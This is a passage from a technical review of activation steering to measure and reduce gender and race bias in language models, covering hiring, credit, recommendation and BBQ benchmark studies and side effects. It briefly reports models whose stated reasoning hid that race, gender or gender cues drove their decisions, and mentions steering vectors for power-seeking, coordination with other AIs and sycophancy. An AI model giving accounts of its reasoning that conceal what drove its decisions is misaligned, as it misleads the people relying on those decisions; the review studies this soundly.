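$$\text{gap} \approx \bar S\,(\alpha_F - \alpha_M),$$

where $\alpha_F$ and $\alpha_M$ are the average positions of women's and men's applications on the steering scale. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap of 0.69 points and the slope of 5.11 imply that stating the applicant's gender moves the representation by only about 0.14 units. The full range from −1 to 1 is 2 units. The most gendered names would have to move it by about 0.83 units, six times as far as the word "female" does.

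That would be strange, since "female" states gender about as clearly as possible. A gender field in a form may have little effect on the model's decisions, or the names may affect credit decisions through something other than gender. Projecting the actual credit applications onto the vector, with a name or a stated gender, would help distinguish these explanations. The existing projections for names come from a prompt where the model's next step is to give a gender, and the signal from a name could be much weaker in the middle of a loan application.

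The mortgage experiment by Tripathy and Buckmann raises the same question, because the pushes that changed decisions were far larger than the ordinary difference between names. There is also evidence that internal sensitivity and unequal outputs can change separately. In *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems built on language models, steering reduced internal sensitivity to users' demographics, but the differences in the recommendations did not fall by a comparable amount.

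Sensitivity to race might help a model avoid stereotypes. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) strengthened the representation of race in layers 5 to 14 of Llama 3 8B. The model's rate of associating Black people with guilt fell from 100 to 82.5 percent, and with weapons from 90 to 70 percent. A model with this sensitivity would fail a test that requires decisions to stay the same when its internal representation of race changes.

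Input tests can also vary more than a single gender field. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) swapped the genders of the people in a dilemma and found that this often changed which decision models supported, even when their output stated that gender had no influence. Which person had which gender affected the decisions more than whether the prompt mentioned gender.

A steep slope is therefore a good reason to look for realistic inputs that produce the same bias. For gender and credit, the names partly confirm the bias, but its size is uncertain. For race and convictions, neither input test reproduced the large effect in Saul-7B, and stating the defendant's race reversed it. Those slopes show that the race vectors can change verdicts, but they are weak evidence that the models would convict Black defendants more often.

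## Using steering to reduce bias

Papers on reducing bias use "debiasing" for two different kinds of steering. One neutralises the attribute, so the model's activations are about the same whether the text is about a woman or a man. The other uses a bias vector to push the model away from stereotyped answers without neutralising gender.

Suppose a man and a woman took a maths test, and someone asks a model which of them failed. If the model picks the woman only because of her gender, neutralising gender removes that reason, but the model may still name one of them at random. A bias vector should make it answer that the text doesn't give enough information. Neutralising is better suited to screening job applications one at a time, because the model has to answer yes or no, so there is no neutral answer for a bias vector to push it towards.

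Neutralising requires only examples of women and men, whereas a bias vector requires examples of biased and unbiased answers, so the researcher has to know which way the bias runs.

### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks neutralised race and gender in models that screen résumés. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers, gave each one names suggesting a Black or white woman or man, and asked the models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt told the model, in one of four wordings, not to discriminate. When the prompts contained little other context, the groups' interview rates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models.

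More realistic prompts widened the gaps. After the researchers added job locations and a description of Meta's culture from its careers page, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. The largest gap across all models and scenarios, including commercial models, was 12 points. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the bias in one scenario, but it came back when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

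Claude 4 Sonnet made different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but it never mentioned either in its written reasoning.

The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text. A vector that pushes against the usual stereotypes would therefore have been a poor choice and could plausibly have made the gaps larger.

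Karvonen and Marks computed their race and gender directions from short synthetic scenarios that a language model wrote for an earlier study, not from résumés. They then used affine editing, which moves each activation's projection to the midpoint between the two groups. Plain addition would not have worked because it moves women's and men's résumés by the same amount. After this edit, the gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. They could edit only the four open models because the method needs access to activations.

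The edit also reduced bias when anonymised résumés hinted at race through a college affiliation. The researchers added membership of an alumni network to each résumé, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory. These colleges may also differ in prestige, but the race direction came from scenarios unrelated to colleges, so the edit's success is fairly good evidence that the models had inferred race.

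However, the edit also changed the models' overall acceptance rates. With realistic context, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5 to 67 percent, while Mistral's fell from 39.7 to 32.9 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain Gemma's rise of 13.5 points. If two equally large groups differ by 12 points, each is 6 points from the average, so moving both to the same rate between the two changes the average by at most 6 points. Even with 12-point gaps for both race and gender, the limit would be 12 points. The edit seems to have made Gemma more lenient towards everyone, which isn't discrimination but would matter to an employer.

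The prompts also left out detailed job descriptions, which real screening would normally include, and the study covered only two races and two genders.

### Removing gender and measuring what is left

Cyberey and colleagues neutralised gender by removing each activation's projection onto a gender vector. A disparity score is the probability of female words minus the probability of male words, and their bias score is the root mean square of the disparity scores. The bias score is 1 if the model is always certain of one gender and 0 if it never favours either. The table shows the bias scores on prompts they had not used to compute the vectors.

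| Model | Before steering | Plain vector | Weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Removal lowered the score in every model, though the plain vector barely lowered it in Llama 3.1. Plain vectors generally did worse because the size of the correction depends on the projection. In Qwen 7B, for example, the plain vector placed some prompts on the female side even though the model associated them with men, so removal shifted them in the wrong direction.

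These scores are misleading as measures of unfairness. The model has to identify which gender a sentence indicates, and many of the sentences contain explicitly gendered words. A model that confidently answers "female" when the sentence contains "she" is right, but its answer counts as bias. Mistral NeMo's score of 0.02 therefore shows that removal hid nearly all the gender information in the prompts, including gender stated outright.

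### Moving a vector to new tasks

A useful vector has to reduce bias in tasks other than the one it came from. Cyberey and colleagues tested this in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their models. One task was to fill in the pronoun in sentences such as "The surgeon assured the patient that __ would do the best possible job." Projections onto the vector correlated strongly with the model's pronoun preferences (0.82), but using the vector to remove bias worked properly only after the researchers reset the neutral point using some of the new sentences.

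In the other task, the researchers asked the model what job a person with a given first name has in a given industry or workplace. They used 100 feminine, 100 masculine and 100 neutral names. Before steering, the titles with the largest gaps between feminine and masculine names included "software engineer" and "product manager" in technology, and "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare. Removal, again with a reset neutral point, narrowed most of these gaps. It also made the model give masculine names vaguer titles, such as "healthcare professional", relatively more often.

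Resetting the neutral point is easy because the new examples need no gender labels. But someone who applies a vector to a new task without checking the neutral point could correct the bias for one gender and barely affect it for the other.

Karvonen and Marks had no such problem, although they took both their directions and their midpoints from synthetic scenarios. They chose those scenarios partly to test how well their method transfers, because an earlier attempt to erase race from two small models had cut bias by about half but transferred poorly between prompt templates. Their method may transfer better because it averages over all tokens and edits every layer. But their models were also much larger than Qwen 1.8B, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters.

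### Recommendations that grew further apart

Neutralising gender can also make a model's outputs *less* equal. *Fair on the Surface?*, the study of recommendation systems, put each user's favourite films or books in two prompts that differed only in a sentence saying that the user was a woman or a man. The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction for gender, removed it at five layers while the model read the prompt, and compared the two lists of ten recommendations.

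| Model and task | Internal difference, before | Internal difference, after | List difference, before | List difference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0.381 | 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.0068 | 0.0009 | 0.400 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.359 | 0.764 |

The internal difference is based on the cosine similarity between the activations for the two prompts. The list difference grows as the lists share fewer titles or rank them differently. Removing the gender direction made the activations more alike in all three cases, but it also made the recommendations less alike, especially in the larger model. The paper concludes that the gender direction can be read from the activations but is "not the sole driver" of the differences in output.

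This is good evidence that removing a readable gender direction doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The model may carry gender in other directions, or recover it at layers the researchers didn't change. But the *increase* could have occurred because setting the projection to zero disrupted the activations in general, as it did in the Gemma-3 models in the hiring study. A disrupted model may change its list after any small change to the prompt, and one different film near the top can alter the rest. Removing a random direction, or changing an irrelevant sentence about the user, would help separate instability from gender bias.

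The recommendation results also differ from the hiring results partly because the two studies measure different things. Karvonen and Marks compare average interview rates, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose an edited model, given 100 résumés, accepts only the woman's version of eight and only the man's version of another eight. The gap in interview rates is zero, even though changing the name changes 16 decisions. The recommendation study compares the lists for each user, so such differences don't cancel. A noisy edit could therefore look excellent by the first measure and harmful by the second. Reporting the share of résumés on which the decision changes with the name would show whether errors cancelled in the hiring study.

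### What a BBQ question tests

Researchers usually test bias vectors on BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, which contains about 58,500 multiple-choice questions. In one, a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old have a meeting the next morning, and the question is who forgot about it. The options are the two people and "Cannot be determined".

Half of the questions are ambiguous, like this one, so the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to answer. These questions test whether a model relies on a stereotype when the information is missing. The other half are disambiguated. In these, the text includes the missing fact and the right answer is one of the two people. They test whether a model follows the text even when it contradicts a stereotype. A model that always answered "Cannot be determined" would be 50 percent accurate, because it would get every ambiguous question right and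 every disambiguated one wrong.

BBQ also has a bias score for each half. For ambiguous questions, it is

$$s = c\,(2q - 1),$$

where $c$ is the share of questions in which the model names a person, and $q$ is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. For disambiguated questions, the score is just $2q - 1$.

Suppose a model names a person in 80 percent of ambiguous questions and follows the stereotype in three quarters of those answers. Its score is 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.4. If steering makes it name a person in only 20 percent of questions, and it still follows the stereotype in three quarters of those answers, the score falls to 0.1. This is an improvement on ambiguous questions, because naming anyone was wrong. It would not be an improvement if the model also stopped answering questions whose answer was in the text.

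### Eight bias vectors

In *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, Lu and Rimsky (2024) computed difference-of-means bias vectors for gender, race and religion. Siddique and colleagues later tested eight vectors in Mistral 7B, adding age, appearance, disability, nationality and socioeconomic status. They changed their method before the paper was published in March 2026, so figures quoted from earlier versions may not match the ones below.

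Each vector came from 300 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same BBQ question and differed only in the answer letter at the end. In a sentence before each question, the researchers asked the model to consider the relevant kind of bias, which improved validation accuracy for six of the eight vectors. They then used validation questions to choose between layers 13 and 14 and to set each coefficient.

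They compared steering with an instruction to be fair, fine-tuning on the same BBQ data, and Self-Debias, in which the model checks its own candidate answers for bias. They tested the methods on BBQ and two other datasets, CLEAR-Bias and StereoSet. CLEAR-Bias uses jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving a stereotyped answer. StereoSet measures whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to their opposites, and its score also increases with ordinary language ability.

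The table gives the average unsteered score on each dataset and the change from each method, in points out of 100. Higher scores are better.

| | BBQ | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered score | 52.1 | 68.5 | 70.6 |
| Steering | +12.8 | +8.3 | +1.1 |
| Instruction to be fair | +8.9 | +5.2 | −3.2 |
| Fine-tuning | +6.2 | +2.2 | +8.8 |
| Self-Debias | +3.3 | +1.6 | Not applicable |

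Steering worked best on BBQ, the source of the vectors, and on CLEAR-Bias. For gender, it raised accuracy on BBQ from 53 to 67 percent and the share of unstereotyped answers on CLEAR-Bias from 61.9 to 77.6 percent. But the plain one-sentence instruction in the prompt reached 76.7 percent on CLEAR-Bias, almost as high as with steering.

Steering worked less well for religion. The abstract reports improvements over prompting and Self-Debias "in all cases", but on BBQ the religion vector scored 58 percent, below both the instruction (65.7) and Self-Debias (62). On StereoSet, the vector lowered the score from 87.6 to 83.5. The study used only one model, a fairly old one with 7 billion parameters.

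### Fewer stereotypes or fewer answers?

Siddique and colleagues report a single accuracy for ambiguous and disambiguated BBQ questions combined, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from answering "Cannot be determined" more often. A vector computed this way could easily encode that answer, since it is the unstereotyped choice in every ambiguous question. All the steered accuracies are above 50 percent, so the model didn't choose "Cannot be determined" every time. But it could have become much better on ambiguous questions and somewhat worse on disambiguated ones.

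*Beyond Bias Scores* (October 2026) removed stereotype directions from several models. In a test of six categories, this changed the answer to "unknown" on 23.1 percent of ambiguous questions, but also on 20.8 percent of 1,500 disambiguated questions, where "unknown" is wrong. Accuracy on disambiguated questions about religion fell from 48.4 to 8.4 percent.

For gender identity in Qwen2.5-7B, steering lowered the ambiguous bias score from 0.078 to 0.006, and the share of ambiguous questions in which the model named a person fell from 61 to 36 percent. By the formula above, naming a person less often would alone have lowered the score only to 0.046, so the model's preference for the stereotype weakened too. On disambiguated questions, the score moved slightly further from zero, from −0.021 to −0.028.

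The researchers call this setting a stress test. They applied removal with a strength of 8. A strength of 1 already removes the whole projection, so a strength of 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large. Changes in how often the model answered accounted for more than half of the change in bias in only 17 percent of 99 configurations. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering hardly affected how often the model answered, but it lowered the disambiguated bias score in all six categories tested. The problem therefore occurs in some configurations but far from all, and reporting both halves of BBQ is the only way to know whether a given vector has it.

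The results on other datasets are consistent with Mistral's gains coming partly from weaker stereotypes and partly from choosing "Cannot be determined" more often. StereoSet has no equivalent of that option, and the average improvement there was only about a point. The larger gain on CLEAR-Bias is better evidence of weaker stereotypes, because at least some of its questions offer only two people or groups to choose from, though a model can still decline to answer.

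It may be possible to design a direction that avoids the problem. *Beyond Bias Scores* also tested directions based on gradients, which measure how small changes in the activation affect the logit of each answer. The researchers took the direction that most changes the preference between the stereotyped and unstereotyped answers, and subtracted the part that affects the "unknown" answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the usual contrastive direction raised the rate of "unknown" answers by 7 percentage points, while removing the new one lowered it by half a point. Removing the new direction also changed the model's preference between the stereotyped and unstereotyped answers about four times as much as removing the contrastive one.

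Skipping the subtraction worked about as well, so the benefit seems to come simply from using gradients. In Llama-3.2-3B, which didn't have the problem, the ordinary direction weakened the preference for stereotyped answers, while the new one slightly strengthened it.

### Steering only when a classifier detects bias

A bias vector applied to every prompt also shifts answers that were already fine. FairSteer, the method of Li and colleagues, tries to avoid this with a linear classifier that uses the last token's activation to predict, before the model answers, whether the answer will be biased. If so, the method adds a difference-of-means vector computed from 110 pairs of BBQ prompts. Otherwise it leaves the activation unchanged.

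The vector should point from biased towards unbiased answers. The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would increase bias, but judging by the surrounding text, this is probably a mistake.

To measure what the classifier contributes, Li and colleagues also ran the vector without it. The table shows accuracy on BBQ, in percent.

| Model | Unsteered | Vector always on | Vector with classifier |
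|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.2 | 39.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.6 | 52.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 62.2 | 90.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3 | 55.5 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2 | 59.8 | 73.4 |

The table omits Vicuna 13B because its results with constant steering are identical to those for Vicuna 7B, which looks like a copying error. Constant steering lowered the bias score for ambiguous questions in Llama 3 and Mistral (from 13.6 to 0.7 in Llama 3, on a scale that runs to 100), but it also made both models less accurate. With the classifier, Llama 3 kept most of the reduction in bias and gained 19 points in accuracy.

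These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers built the classifier's dataset from all 58,492 BBQ questions and then tested the method on the same questions. They set aside a fifth of the dataset for validation and trained on the rest, so the classifier had already seen most of the test questions. A classifier that has learned which questions tend to draw biased answers from the model will seem better at detecting bias than it would be on new questions.

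Results on other datasets are a better guide, and they vary a lot. On UnQover, another set of questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 20.8 to 58 percent. On CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities of stereotyped sentences and their counterparts, the stereotype score fell by only 0.4 to 1.5 points across the six models. GPT-4 also rated stereotyping in the models' open-ended text on a scale of 0 to 100. The ratings fell from 20.3 to 14.2 for Vicuna 13B, but only from 19.4 to 19.2 for Llama 3.

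Large gains on BBQ and UnQover alongside tiny ones on CrowS-Pairs again suggest that the vector works mostly by making models more likely to answer that they can't tell. A debiasing prompt, which Li and colleagues tested for comparison, can make a model give that answer too often. With the prompt, Llama 3 scored 99.8 percent on UnQover and had almost no bias on ambiguous BBQ questions, but its overall BBQ accuracy fell to 55.5 percent, close to what a model would score by always answering "unknown". FairSteer's 90.2 percent is too high to come from that strategy, so the classifier did help the model answer when it should, at least on familiar questions.

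### When gender should affect the answer

Neutralising gender assumes that gender is irrelevant to the task, which is reasonable for hiring but dangerous for medicine. Doctors use a higher haemoglobin threshold for anaemia in men than in women, so a value between the two thresholds is normal for a woman and low for a man. A model whose activations sit at the midpoint between "female" and "male" has no basis for classifying such a value. The possible causes of lower abdominal pain also depend on the patient's sex, and a model that can't use this information might fail to suggest a pregnancy test.

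Most models in the later audit by Cyberey and colleagues changed little on medical exam questions when steered between "male" and "female". This is only mildly reassuring, because if few of the questions depend on the patient's sex, serious errors on those few could barely affect the average.

The usual definitions of bias don't determine which differences are acceptable. Cyberey and colleagues (2025) define gender bias as any difference in a model's predictions that comes from how it represents femininity and masculinity, and say that whether it is harmful depends on the context. By that definition, a correct diagnosis that depends on the patient's sex counts as bias, so removing that dependence would improve the model's bias score even though it would harm the patient.

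Less serious cases are much more common. For example, a reference letter for a woman should normally call her "she", and a summary of a story should keep its characters' genders. The experiment that strengthened the representation of race in Llama 3 8B suggested that representing an attribute can even help a model avoid stereotypes.

Karvonen and Marks therefore aim only to stop race and gender from affecting particular decisions, and accept that the model may still associate nurses with caregiving. This is easiest in a dedicated screening tool, where the developer knows every input is a job application. A general chatbot may get a résumé in one message and a list of symptoms in the next, so it would need a way to detect when gender matters. FairSteer's classifier doesn't do this, because Li and colleagues trained it to detect stereotyped answers.

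A bias vector seems safer in medicine because it leaves information about the patient's sex in place. But if it also makes the model more likely to say it can't tell, it could keep the model from giving a diagnosis that the symptoms and the patient's sex clearly support. Before using either method in a medical system, a developer should test it on pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's sex, including pairs where the correct answer changes and pairs where it stays the same.

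## Side effects on fluency, ability and other attributes

A vector that makes a character female can also make the prose repetitive, lower the model's scores on unrelated tests, or make the character younger. These side effects have different causes, so a coefficient that avoids one may not avoid the others.

### Why large doses break the text

During training, the later layers only receive activations that the earlier layers produce. Adding a small vector usually keeps the activation within the range seen in training, but adding a large one creates combinations that the later layers were not trained to process.

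Part of the damage follows from geometry. Most models rescale the activation before each layer uses it, so adding a long vector shrinks the rest of the activation. If the vector is perpendicular to the original activation and $d$ times as long, the original activation is scaled by $1/\sqrt{1+d^2}$. Steering also adds the same vector to many tokens, which makes their activations more alike. Two activations of equal length that are perpendicular to each other and to the vector end up with a cosine similarity of $d^2/(1+d^2)$.

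| Dose | Remaining strength of the original content | Similarity of two unrelated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.96 |

At a dose of 2, information about the sentence's topic and grammar reaches the next layer at less than half strength, and different tokens have similar activations. This probably helps explain why heavily steered models repeat themselves and may contribute to the reduced diversity across texts. Each repeated word also becomes context for the next one. Real activations share some components and later layers respond nonlinearly, so the table is only a rough guide.

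Steering can push a model's text off topic while leaving its grammar mostly intact. An early example comes from Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which steered Claude 3 Sonnet with features from a sparse autoencoder instead of difference-of-means vectors. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives the model's completions of "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offered six endings, one of which used "he". With a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" at a factor of 5, it gave one ending with "she" and added a comment about nursing being a historically female field. At a factor of 12, it didn't mention the nurse and rambled in mostly grammatical sentences about getting more men into elementary teaching.

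The point at which this happens depends on more than the coefficient. Ma used coefficients of up to 30, although earlier work had suggested that models may produce nonsense above 15. In all 1,891 combinations, at least as many trials passed the arithmetic check as in the unsteered baseline, probably because the injected vector was so short. In the study of writing styles associated with women and men, however, a coefficient of 30 made Llama 3.2 3B incoherent.

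A vector can also start to lose its effect before the text becomes visibly incoherent. When Ogasawara and colleagues steered Llama 2 towards seeking power, the score for that trait peaked at about α = 0.5 and then fell, so adding the full difference between the two averages (α = 1) was too much. They now use training data to find each vector's usable range, then rescale that range to run from −1 to 1.

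### Losses on knowledge tests

A steered model can write fluently and still give more wrong answers. The usual check is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school, university and professional subjects. Anthropic tested 29 features related to social bias and politics, with steering factors from −20 to 20. For all of them, accuracy stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The range was similar on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Since features for different topics had the same limits, the loss of accuracy probably depended more on how strongly the model was steered than on the concept.

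*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering the much smaller Phi-3 Mini lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning.

The best figures for gender and race come from the hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, who moved both projections to a midpoint at every token in every layer.

| Model | Points lost on MMLU | Score with the edit (%) | Score without it (%) |
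|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.10 | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.48 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.11 | 76.2 | 77.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.71 | 69.5 | 73.2 |

The first two losses are negligible for most purposes. The loss in Gemma-3 12B is more serious than it looks, because guessing among MMLU's four options gives 25 percent, and the edit removed about 8 percent of the model's score above that level.

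The edit affects results on MMLU even though most of its questions have nothing to do with an applicant's race or gender. One likely reason is that the midpoint came from short scenarios about people. A chemistry question has its own typical projection on the gender direction, and the edit moves every token in it to a value that suits text about job or loan applicants.

Long activations, the cause that Karvonen and Marks suggest, can't fully explain why setting the projections to zero broke the Gemma-3 models. If an activation and its projection are both ten times as long, removing the projection changes the activation by the same proportion.

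The problem arises if much of the extra length lies along the direction being removed. Suppose an activation has a length of 100, and the average projection onto that direction is 61 for women and 59 for men. Removing the projection takes away about 60, a dose of 0.6, and the edit does this in every layer. Moving the projection to the midpoint changes it by only about 1. The gender difference is 2, and the rest is a shared component that later layers probably depend on.

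Dividing each entry of the difference of means by its standard deviation reduced the drop in MMLU scores in the Gemma-3 models. This may be because a few very large entries can dominate a plain difference of means, and the division gives them less weight if they also vary a lot.

The edit's effect on hiring decisions also depended on the prompt. With simple prompts that gave little context, it changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 percentage points in any model, so testing only those prompts would not have revealed the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B.

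In the audit by Cyberey and colleagues, steering changed results on medical exam questions only slightly, which suggests that it leaves general medical knowledge intact. However, the researchers had removed the gender questions in which the patient's biological sex could affect the clinical outcome, so the audit doesn't test the diagnoses that steering is most likely to make worse.

### Spillover into other attributes

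Adding a vector changes the projection on every direction that isn't perpendicular to it. If $\hat a$ is a unit vector for another attribute, that projection changes by

$$\alpha\,(v \cdot \hat a) = \alpha\,\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. In the worked example, the raw gender vector was (4, −2, 0) and the age vector, older minus younger, was (0, 2, 0). Adding the gender vector at α = 1 lowers the projection on age by 2. This is the full difference between the older and younger groups, so the character becomes much younger as well as female.

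The partial vector (4, 0, 0) leaves age unchanged at the steered layer, but the shift toward "female" can still cause later layers to add other attributes associated with women, which may include youth. Subtracting the age component therefore prevents only direct spillover.

Anthropic found that steering a feature sometimes affected other attributes more than the intended one. Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score on BBQ by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed it by only 3.9 points.

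The researchers had labelled the features by the kinds of text in which they were active, but these labels were a poor guide to their effects. Spillover could also be useful. Strengthening a feature for presenting multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories without lowering accuracy. A neutrality feature also reduced bias but lowered accuracy somewhat.

Written instructions have similar side effects. When Durmus and colleagues told the model that it generally supported abortion rights, it chose anti-immigration answers 16.3 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent when they told it that it generally opposed abortion. The pattern wasn't entirely regular, since telling it that it *strongly* supported abortion rights gave 40.9 percent. Still, people's opinions on these two subjects tend to go together, and a model that has learned this from its training data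 may connect them whatever method is used to change the first. Some spillover therefore comes from this learned association, and better contrast sets wouldn't remove it.

Steering gender had much smaller measured effects on other variables in the two studies of simulated decisions. In Ma's dictator game, the few effects mostly involved whether the character expected to meet the recipient, and the unusual baseline could explain those. The steering was also too weak to affect other variables much.

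The variables in the prompt also explained less of the model's giving after steering. Pseudo-R², a measure of how well the regression fits, fell from 0.077 in the baseline to an average of 0.050. Ma attributes the fall to an extra push towards a decision, which isn't included as a variable in the regression. But the push was the same in every trial of a run, so it couldn't by itself add unexplained variation between trials. The baseline may again have been unusual.

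Cyberey and colleagues checked whether steering gender changed how the models used the financial information in credit applications. They used the shares of variation from their test of first names, known as first-order Sobol' indices. For a variable $x_i$ and predictions $y$, the index is

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_i]\bigr)}{\text{Var}(y)}$$

The index's numerator measures how much the average prediction varies between, for example, applicants with different credit histories. Steering with either of two gender vectors changed the index by at most 0.01 for the five most important variables in each of the four models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the state of the applicant's checking account had an index of 0.15 with or without steering. Adding first names to the applications raised the index to 0.22.

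This is good evidence that steering preserved the models' use of financial information better than adding names did, but much weaker evidence that the vectors contained only gender. If a "female" vector also made every applicant seem younger or poorer, it could shift all the predictions by about the same amount, and the shares of variation would hardly change. Measuring how far steering moves the activations along separate age and class directions would be a more direct check for this. The original test also averaged over coefficients from 0 to 1, so it didn't cover steering towards "male".

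### Adding several vectors at once

The simplest way to make a character both female and older is to add a vector for each attribute. How well this works depends on the angle between the vectors. If two unit vectors have a cosine similarity of $c$, their sum has a length of $\sqrt{2+2c}$. This is 1.41 for perpendicular vectors, but 1.93 for a similarity of 0.87, which Ogasawara and colleagues found between the vectors for the tendencies to seek power and to coordinate with other AIs. Subtracting one of these vectors from the other leaves a length of only 0.51. Steering with correlated vectors therefore tends to overshoot when both are added, and the vectors largely cancel when one is subtracted.

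Simply adding steering vectors gave little control over correlated traits in Llama 2. The researchers measured how far they could move one trait's score, an average logit difference, while steering another trait up or down. For strongly correlated pairs, the range under addition averaged 1.55 with the second trait steered down and 1.79 with it steered up. Setting each projection to a target value, one after the other, raised these averages to 3.22 and 3.04. The researchers' own method, which makes the vectors orthogonal and sets both projections together, gave 3.22 and 3.51. Most of the gain came from setting projections instead of adding vectors. The orthogonal method's main benefit is that the order of the traits no longer matters.

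The traits still interfere because the method uses the original trait vectors, which overlap. It describes each activation as a combination of these vectors plus a remainder, and then changes the amount of each vector. Raising the amount of the first vector by 1 adds that whole vector, so with a similarity of 0.87, the projection on the second vector also rises by 0.87.

A partial vector would leave the second projection unchanged. However, it would have to be about twice as long ($1/\sqrt{1-0.87^2} \approx 2.03$) to move the first projection by 1, and adding a longer vector is more likely to damage the text.

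Steering against sycophancy can also reduce warmth, and correcting for this may not fully restore it. Without steering, Llama 2 scored 85 for sycophancy and 61.5 for warmth. Steering against sycophancy alone lowered these scores to 46 and 26.5. Adding a warmth vector raised warmth to only 30, while the orthogonal method raised it to 43. Sycophancy was 51.5 in both cases.

The researchers also combined three vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, one each to make answers less biased, less toxic and more truthful. The table shows how often the model preferred the desired answer on a test of each trait.

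| Method | Bias (BBQ) | Toxicity (ToxiGen) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| Adding the vectors at full length | 48.0% | 47.0% | 43.5% |
| Adding them within their usable ranges | 59.0% | 81.0% | 54.0% |
| Setting the projections in turn | 72.0% | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| Setting them with the orthogonal method | 69.5% | 95.0% | 78.5% |

Adding all three vectors at full length gave results no better than guessing between two answers. Limiting each vector to its usable range recovered much of the lost performance, but plain addition still didn't improve on the unsteered model. Setting the projections did improve on it, and the orthogonal method was slightly worse on all three tests than setting them in turn.

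Another option is to add each vector at a different layer. Kang and colleagues did this for the language and length of answers, using layers 6 and 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Combining these two vectors generally worked worse than written instructions, and the results varied widely between languages. But steering both language and compliance with harmful requests worked better than instructions.

They suggest that this is because the vectors for language and conciseness overlap slightly in late layers, while those for language and compliance are closer to perpendicular. However, they added the vectors in early and middle layers, where even language and conciseness were almost perpendicular. The comparison with instructions may matter more. Models readily follow a request to be brief but often refuse harmful requests, so steering can more easily outperform instructions on compliance.

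Neither study combined two social attributes. Karvonen and Marks did edit race and gender together, but they moved projections to a midpoint, which adds much less length than pushing every activation towards one group.

### Hand-coded failures in counter-narratives

Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan (2026), in *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*, classified a steered model's failures by hand. The model was their entry in a competition to write counter-narratives, which are respectful replies to biased statements such as "Girls are bad at science". They steered Gemma-3-4B at layer 16 and used a strict prompt that asked for a single sentence. Their system came sixth out of seven, scoring about 85 percent for both politeness and coherence but 65 percent for quality and relevance.

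The steering direction was the first principal component of the differences between paired biased and inclusive sentences, not the average difference. Standard software for computing principal components subtracts the average first. If the researchers used it that way, they discarded the difference of means and kept the direction in which the pairs' differences varied most. Their failures may therefore be weak evidence about difference-of-means vectors.

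They assigned each of 47 outputs to one kind of failure.

| Failure | Outputs | Statement | What the model wrote about people of all genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed more than necessary | 25 | "Girls are bad at science" | They "can excel in STEM fields" |
| Drifted to related concepts | 11 | "Girls are naive" | They "possess innocence and vulnerability" |
| Kept the negative claim | 5 | "Boys are careless" | They "lack awareness and responsibility" |
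| Steered too strongly | 4 | "Women belong only in the kitchen" | They "have diverse interests and deserve autonomy" |
| Repeated or fused words | 2 | "Boys are reckless" | They "can exhibitimpulsivenessandheedcaution" |

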